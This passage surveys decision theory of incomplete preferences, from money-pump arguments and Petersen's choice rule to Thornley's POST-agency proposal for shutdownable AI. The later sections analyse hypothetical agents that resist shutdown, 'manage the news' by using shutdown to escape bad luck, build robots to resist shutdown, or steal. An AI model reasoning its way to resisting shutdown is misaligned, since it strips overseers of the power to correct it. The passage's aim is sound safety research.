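The agent's preference for the coin flip is odd, because it prefers neither X nor Y to Z, yet it prefers a gamble that is certain to yield one of them. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, develops this into a case against independence. His principle of Negative Dominance is that if one gamble is strictly preferred to another, then some possible outcome of the first is strictly preferred to some possible outcome of the second. The principle is hard to dispute for complete preferences, because it then means that one gamble cannot be better than another if every outcome of the second is at least as good as every outcome of the first.

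Lederman's example is a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Write (4, −2) for gaining four apples and losing two oranges. The consumer prefers neither (4, −2) nor (−2, 4) to (0, 0), which is keeping what they have. Suppose they also value any gamble in which only one fruit varies at its average. Independence then leads to a conflict with Negative Dominance:

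1. A coin flip between (4, 0) and (−4, 0) is level with (0, 0), and so is one between (0, 4) and (0, −4).
2. By independence, a gamble with equal chances of all four outcomes is also level with (0, 0).
3. Replacing (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4), makes the gamble strictly better.
4. In the improved gamble, (0, 4) and (−4, 4) differ only in apples, so an even chance of each is worth (−2, 4). Likewise, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is worth (4, −2).
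5. The consumer therefore strictly prefers a coin flip between (−2, 4) and (4, −2) to (0, 0).

Yet they will end up with only one of the two outcomes, and they prefer neither to what they have.

Those who want to keep independence can give up Negative Dominance instead, and Lederman acknowledges that sets of utility functions already provide a theory for doing so. On that theory, the coin flip is worth its average, (1, 1), which is better than (0, 0). If an apple is worth s and an orange t, both positive, the two outcomes are worth 4s − 2t and 4t − 2s, which add up to 2(s + t). Since this sum is positive, at every rate of exchange at least one outcome is an improvement and the gamble as a whole is worth taking. The consumer has only failed to settle which outcome is the improvement. This seems a good reply if the gaps in the consumer's preferences reflect indecision among complete rankings.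 It is weaker if the consumer simply has no view about the trade, since there is then no reason why those rankings should govern the consumer's choices.

Preferences based on a set of utility functions can satisfy Negative Dominance. Lederman shows that the principle holds if the set includes every function that never falls as either fruit increases. But some of these functions jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so the consumer does not value a gamble over apples alone at its average number of apples. The conflict arises for a consumer who does value such gambles this way, and it is hard to see why doing so would be irrational.

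Lederman also shows that one can keep Negative Dominance and restrict independence. In his alternative, the consumer values a gamble at its average only when they can rank all of its outcomes against each other. They would take a coin flip between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) but need not take the one between (4, −2) and (−2, 4), although both average (1, 1). One drawback is that Lederman has not found a utility formula for the theory. Another is that the usual explanation for failures of independence, an agent's concern for security, doesn't fit the failures here. In step 2, for instance, the consumer regards each coin flip as level with (0, 0) but doesn't regard an even mixture of the two flips that way.

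Even a consumer who has only the preferences that this theory requires has an expected-utility completion, such as the ranking by the expected total number of fruit. But every such completion keeps the consumer's ties and satisfies independence, so by the five steps above it strictly prefers the coin flip to (0, 0), a preference the consumer lacks. The dispute over independence is about whether the consumer may rationally turn down a gamble that every expected-utility completion ranks above (0, 0).

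## Whether agents must complete their preferences to avoid losses

Consistent preferences always have a completion, but that alone gives an agent no reason to adopt one. Some writers on AI safety think there is a reason, which is that an agent with gaps in its preferences will lose things it could have kept.

### The money pump

In the example with A, A− and B, suppose the agent can take A now or go on to a choice between B and A−. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may go on. It doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may then take A−. A short-sighted agent may do both and end up with A− when it could have had A.

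The agent's preferences allow this loss but do not force it, since the agent could also have taken A at the start or B at the end. Cyclic preferences are worse, because an agent that strictly prefers x to y, y to z and z to x will pay for every trade that takes it round the cycle. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, shows that when an agent's preferences are Suzumura-consistent and outcomes are certain, no series of trades can force the agent into a loss, even if it never looks ahead.

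In a 2023 essay, Thornley reviewed the theorems that writers cite to show that an agent must maximise expected utility or incur losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives axioms that are equivalent to maximising expected utility and doesn't concern losses. Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The remaining arguments are money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

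Thornley proposes that an agent avoid such losses by never choosing an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has passed up A will then take B over A−. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the choices ahead, the rule never requires it to act against a strict preference. Suppose it turns down A for a choice between C and D, and the rule forbids D because the agent strictly prefers A to D. Taking C would go against its preferences only if it strictly preferred D to C. But then it would strictly prefer A to both, and with foresight it would have taken A at the start.

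### Contracts between subagents

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, reply that gaps in an agent's preferences still lead to losses. They imagine that the two of them, John and David, must share a pizza.

| Pizza | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David receive a few random offers to swap their current pizza for another, and accept only if both prefer the new one. Together they act like one agent with incomplete preferences, with pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy corresponding to A, A− and B. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

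John and David can fix this with a contract in which John gives up his veto on the first swap and David gives up his on the second. The pair then rank anchovy between pepperoni and mushroom, which is one of the five completions in the example.

The contract may need to be randomized. Suppose that 10% of the time the pair hold mushroom and are offered anchovy, and 40% of the time they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If both always gave up their vetoes, David would lose more in the second case than he gained in the first. But if David gives up his veto only a quarter of the time, anchovy becomes pepperoni 10% of the time, as often as mushroom becomes anchovy. The chance of anchovy then stays the same, while the chance of mushroom falls by 10 percentage points and the chance of pepperoni rises by the same amount, which benefits both of them.

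Wentworth and Lorell argue that this trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and ranks neither against a third. If there is no such trio, treating every unranked pair as a tie gives a transitive ranking, which on a finite set has a utility function. They conclude that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximise utility. They build the completed ranking step by step and use no extension theorem. They list as weak points that John and David must expect the same offers, and that the two look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest that this mixture could still be realistic if a designer or training process with foresight shapes an agent that has none.

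Thornley answered that the loss comes from the veto rule, not from the gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent could instead rule out any series of trades that is worse than another available series, and choose freely among the rest. If it foresees that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it will make at least the first swap, so it never ends up with mushroom. If it doesn't foresee this, it may lose out, but it has no reason to change its preferences because it doesn't know what it missed.

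A designer with foresight might still want to complete the agent's preferences, but that depends on which trades are likely. Suppose that half the time an agent that sticks with A misses an improved A, and half the time an agent that sticks with B misses an improved B. If the agent sticks with A with probability p, its chance of missing out is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is, so giving it a fixed preference between A and B doesn't help.

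Wentworth objected that real agents don't know which trades will come. Thornley replied that they can treat uncertain trades as gambles. It is then less clear what counts as a loss. Suppose that going on yields B, with some chance of a later swap to A+, an improved A. The researcher Jeremy Gillen argued at first that this beats taking A, because it never turns out worse than A and sometimes turns out better. But here "never worse" includes outcomes that the agent cannot rank against A. Thornley showed that this standard leads to a cycle. Let each pair in brackets give the outcomes of a coin flip on heads and on tails:

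B > (B−, A+) > A > (A−, B+) > B.

By Suzumura's theorem, preferences that contain this cycle have no completion, so Gillen's standard cannot show that an agent should complete its preferences.

### Petersen's choice rule

Petersen turns Thornley's idea into a general rule, starting from a rule that Bradley proposed for consistent preferences. Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, removes every option that is strictly worse than another, then every option that is level with one already removed, and so on. Among the teacher's three students, it removes Bob because Ann is above him, then Carol because she is level with Bob. This fits the completions, which all put Ann above Carol.

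Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this test to whole plans. At each point, the agent may pick any plan still open that passes the test and was not strictly worse than another plan at an earlier point. In the money pump, the plans that end in A and B pass at the start, but the plan that ends in A− does not. If the agent goes on and A is no longer available, A− passes because only B is left to compare it with. The agent still avoids A− because it was strictly worse than A, which was available earlier.

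When outcomes are certain, an agent that follows the rule can reach exactly the endpoints that passed the test at the start, so it never chooses a dominated plan. Petersen proves a similar result under uncertainty for agents that replan at every step, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. For agents that reason backwards from their final choices, the result holds without this condition.

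Petersen's framework relies on Suzumura's extension theorem, which Petersen takes from Bossert and Suzumura and which is a special case of Duggan's theorem. Suzumura's theorem guarantees that a completion exists, but the proofs about plans show that the agent does not need one to avoid losses.

### Acting as if the gaps were filled

An agent that avoids the money pump ends up with A or B. Both are undominated, so each has a completion that ranks it first, and anyone who sees only this run can describe the agent as having had that completion all along. But if the agent picks B over A on one occasion and A− over B on another, no completion fits both picks.

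An agent with foresight can rule out even that pair of picks. Suppose the agent plans both choices together, keeps both prizes, and doesn't care about their order. Picking B and then A− is worse than picking A and then B, because the agent ends up with A− and B instead of A and B. The other three plans are undominated, and each fits some completion. Petersen gives an example with the same structure, where the only dominated plan is also the only one that fits no completion.

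This holds for any series of choices if the agent compares collections of prizes item by item. When a series of picks fits no completion, some of the picks form a cycle:

- the agent picked x₁ over y₁, and y₁ is at least as good as x₂;
- the agent picked x₂ over y₂, and y₂ is at least as good as x₃;
- and so on back to x₁, with a strict preference somewhere.

Replacing each of these picks with the option the agent passed over then gives a better collection. So if an agent avoids dominated plans, the choices it planned together will always be consistent with some completion of its preferences.

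Wentworth made a similar objection in a comment on Petersen's post. He argued that the rule moves the completion to the start, because the agent chooses a plan and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Gillen added that designers who would accept any of several completions could pick one and build it into the agent.

Petersen replied that what matters is which plans were permissible when the agent chose. A mule that cannot rank hay against water may pick one arbitrarily. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay, and it might go to the water if offered the same choice again.

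The objection seems right about behaviour within a single planned run, but it doesn't show that the agent has completed its preferences. The completion that fits one run may not fit the next, so someone who attributed it to the agent would make false predictions. An agent that merely happened to pick B over A also has no reason to pay a little to make B more likely, as it would if it preferred B.

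The dispute was also about how many subagents are needed to represent a gap in an agent's preferences. In an example with one outcome in which the agent's shutdown button is pressed and two in which it is not, Wentworth used two subagents, while Petersen listed all five completions. Both sets recover the same preferences, but the two subagents are only one way of representing them. Showing that two imagined subagents could strike a bargain doesn't show that the agent has a reason to carry it out.

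Thornley has conceded that a gap in an agent's preferences can survive money pumps and still disappear for some other reason. An agent usually has a reason to protect its preferences, because changing them would lead it to make choices that it now regards as worse. Filling a gap doesn't lead to such choices, so the agent may not mind if someone fills it.

### How far trammelling can go

Petersen uses "trammelling" for the process in which repeated choices shrink the set of options an agent may permissibly choose. According to Petersen, it doesn't occur if the agent knows all the choices it will face, because the plan it adopts at the start already covers them. It also doesn't occur if the agent discovers new choices among outcomes it already knew were available.

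An agent's preferences can in effect become more complete when new outcomes appear. Suppose the agent turns down A for B and only then learns that it could swap B for A−. It must now keep B, because A− is worse than A, which it knowingly turned down. The agent therefore acts as if it prefers B to A−, though it began with no preference between them.

Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent ranks every pair within a class but no pair from different classes. Petersen proves that the agent's choice then remains arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes, because the best option in each class is never ruled out. In the example, A and A− form one class and B another, so the agent can always choose freely between A and B.

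The limit depends on this neat division. The pizza preferences lack it, because cheese is ranked below both mushroom and anchovy, which are not ranked against each other. Most gaps in human preferences probably lack it too, since a large enough improvement in the legal career would make it preferable to the clarinet. Petersen's proof also doesn't cover chance events when the agent doesn't know what choices lie ahead.

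### Gaps that keep an agent willing to shut down

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between trajectories of equal length. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until the agent shuts down. The gaps in the agent's preferences would then divide neatly by length, since it would have no preference between a longer trajectory and a shorter one, however good the longer one is. The aim is an agent that pursues its goals but doesn't care when it shuts down.

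From this and some further assumptions, Thornley derives a rule for gambles. If two gambles give the same lengths some chance of occurring, the agent works out each gamble's expected utility for each length separately and adds up the results, ignoring how likely each length is.

| Action | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) |
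| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |

Resisting shutdown yields more paperclips on average, 1.8 against 1.2. But for any given length of life, it yields one fewer paperclip, so Thornley's agent allows shutdown. Trammelling matters here because if the gaps in the agent's preferences closed in favour of longer lives, it might accept that loss.

Thornley expects that competent agents will never be completely certain that a given length is impossible. Once deployed, they would therefore choose only between gambles that give the same lengths some chance, and their preferences over those gambles are complete. The money pump against incompleteness hardly arises, because the gaps in an agent's preferences affect its choices by shaping how it ranks gambles.

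The proposal still gives up independence. In one of Thornley's examples, X gives an 80% chance of $1 in a short life and a 20% chance of $6 in a long one. Y gives a 20% chance of $1 in a short life and an 80% chance of $5 in a long one. Z gives $1 in a long life for certain. The agent prefers X to Y, because X pays more in a long life and the same in a short one. But it prefers an even mixture of Y and Z to an even mixture of X and Z. Given a long life, the mixture with Y is worth about $2.78 on average and the mixture with X about $1.83, because Y's $5 is more likely than X's $6.

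This case separates the two kinds of completion. The agent's preferences over gambles are transitive, so by Duggan's theorem they have completions. None of these maximises expected utility, because each keeps both of the agent's strict preferences and so violates independence. The agent cannot become an expected-utility maximiser by filling the gaps unless it also gives up a preference it already has. Thornley acknowledges that money pumps against violations of independence might give the agent a reason to do that. He answers that changing its own preferences would be difficult for an agent and use up resources, and that it would choose the method that used the fewest, which its overseers would probably notice.

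### Gillen's shutdown case

Gillen's case applies the pizza trick to shutdown. An agent learns whether it is lucky (90%) or unlucky (10%), and then either shuts itself down or continues. Continuing leads to L if the agent is lucky and U if it is unlucky, while shutting down leads to S. The agent prefers L to U but ranks neither against S. By default, it shuts down half the time, whatever it learns.

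| Policy | L | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down half the time | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Always shut down if unlucky, and 44.4% of the time if lucky | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The second policy leaves the chance of shutdown unchanged and moves 5 percentage points from U to L. Thornley's agent prefers it to the default policy, as does any agent that satisfies independence. No completion fits the default policy, because S would have to be ranked equally with both L and U. The second policy fits the completion that ranks S equally with L. An undominated policy can randomise after good news or after bad news, but not after both. This is good evidence that planning produces behaviour that matches a completion.

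This is a problem for safety because the agent now uses shutdown to get rid of bad luck. Thornley calls this "managing the news" and accepts that his proposal allows it. In his version, the agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown if a coin lands the right way. If the robot is free, building it raises the agent's total over the two relevant lengths from 4.5 to about 5.3, so the agent builds it. If the robot costs $1, building it would lower the total to about 3.3, and on these figures any cost above about 42 cents is enough to deter the agent.

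Thornley's other defence is that the agent would have to be able to bind itself, because once it knows how the coin landed, it would rather not give up what resisting shutdown requires. This is in tension with his answer to money pumps, that an agent can make a plan and stick to it. He can reply that avoiding the money pump only requires the plan to settle choices between unranked options, whereas giving something up to resist shutdown means acting against a strict preference. But in Gillen's case the agent gives up nothing by shutting down or by continuing, and it ranks neither L nor U against S, so it can carry out the whole plan without acting against any preference. The defence therefore depends on making the agent give something up to interfere with shutdown.

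### Is the safeguard worth its cost?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that agents are less useful if they are indifferent to how long they live. He discusses experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button lengthened the episode. The agents learned to vary episode length and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed. But an agent that preferred more coins would usually press the button. Thorstad notes that the loss from not pressing it has no limit, since the longer episode could contain any number of coins.

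Thornley could reply that these agents randomise because they choose between definite lengths, which deployed agents will not do. But ignoring the probabilities of different lengths also has a drawback, as one of Thornley's examples shows. An agent can earn $1 honestly and have a 99% chance of continuing, or steal $2 and have a 1% chance of continuing. If it continues, it earns another $100. The agent steals, although the expected totals are $100 for working and $3 for stealing. Thornley's remedy is to shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That is reasonable if the main danger is an agent that resists correction. Thorstad argues that the case for expecting agents to resist shutdown when catastrophe threatens still needs substantial further assumptions and evidence, and that clarifying how far agents resist shutdown would help to judge whether the drawback is worth accepting.

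Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, want AI systems to recognise gaps in human preferences. A person forced to choose between options they cannot rank may choose differently each time, and so look irrational to a system that learns from those choices. For shutdown, they instead propose a lexicographic ranking, in which obeying a shutdown instruction comes before any gain on the task. This gives up continuity, whereas Thornley's proposal gives up completeness and independence. Every completion keeps the strict preference for obeying, so trammelling cannot remove this safeguard.
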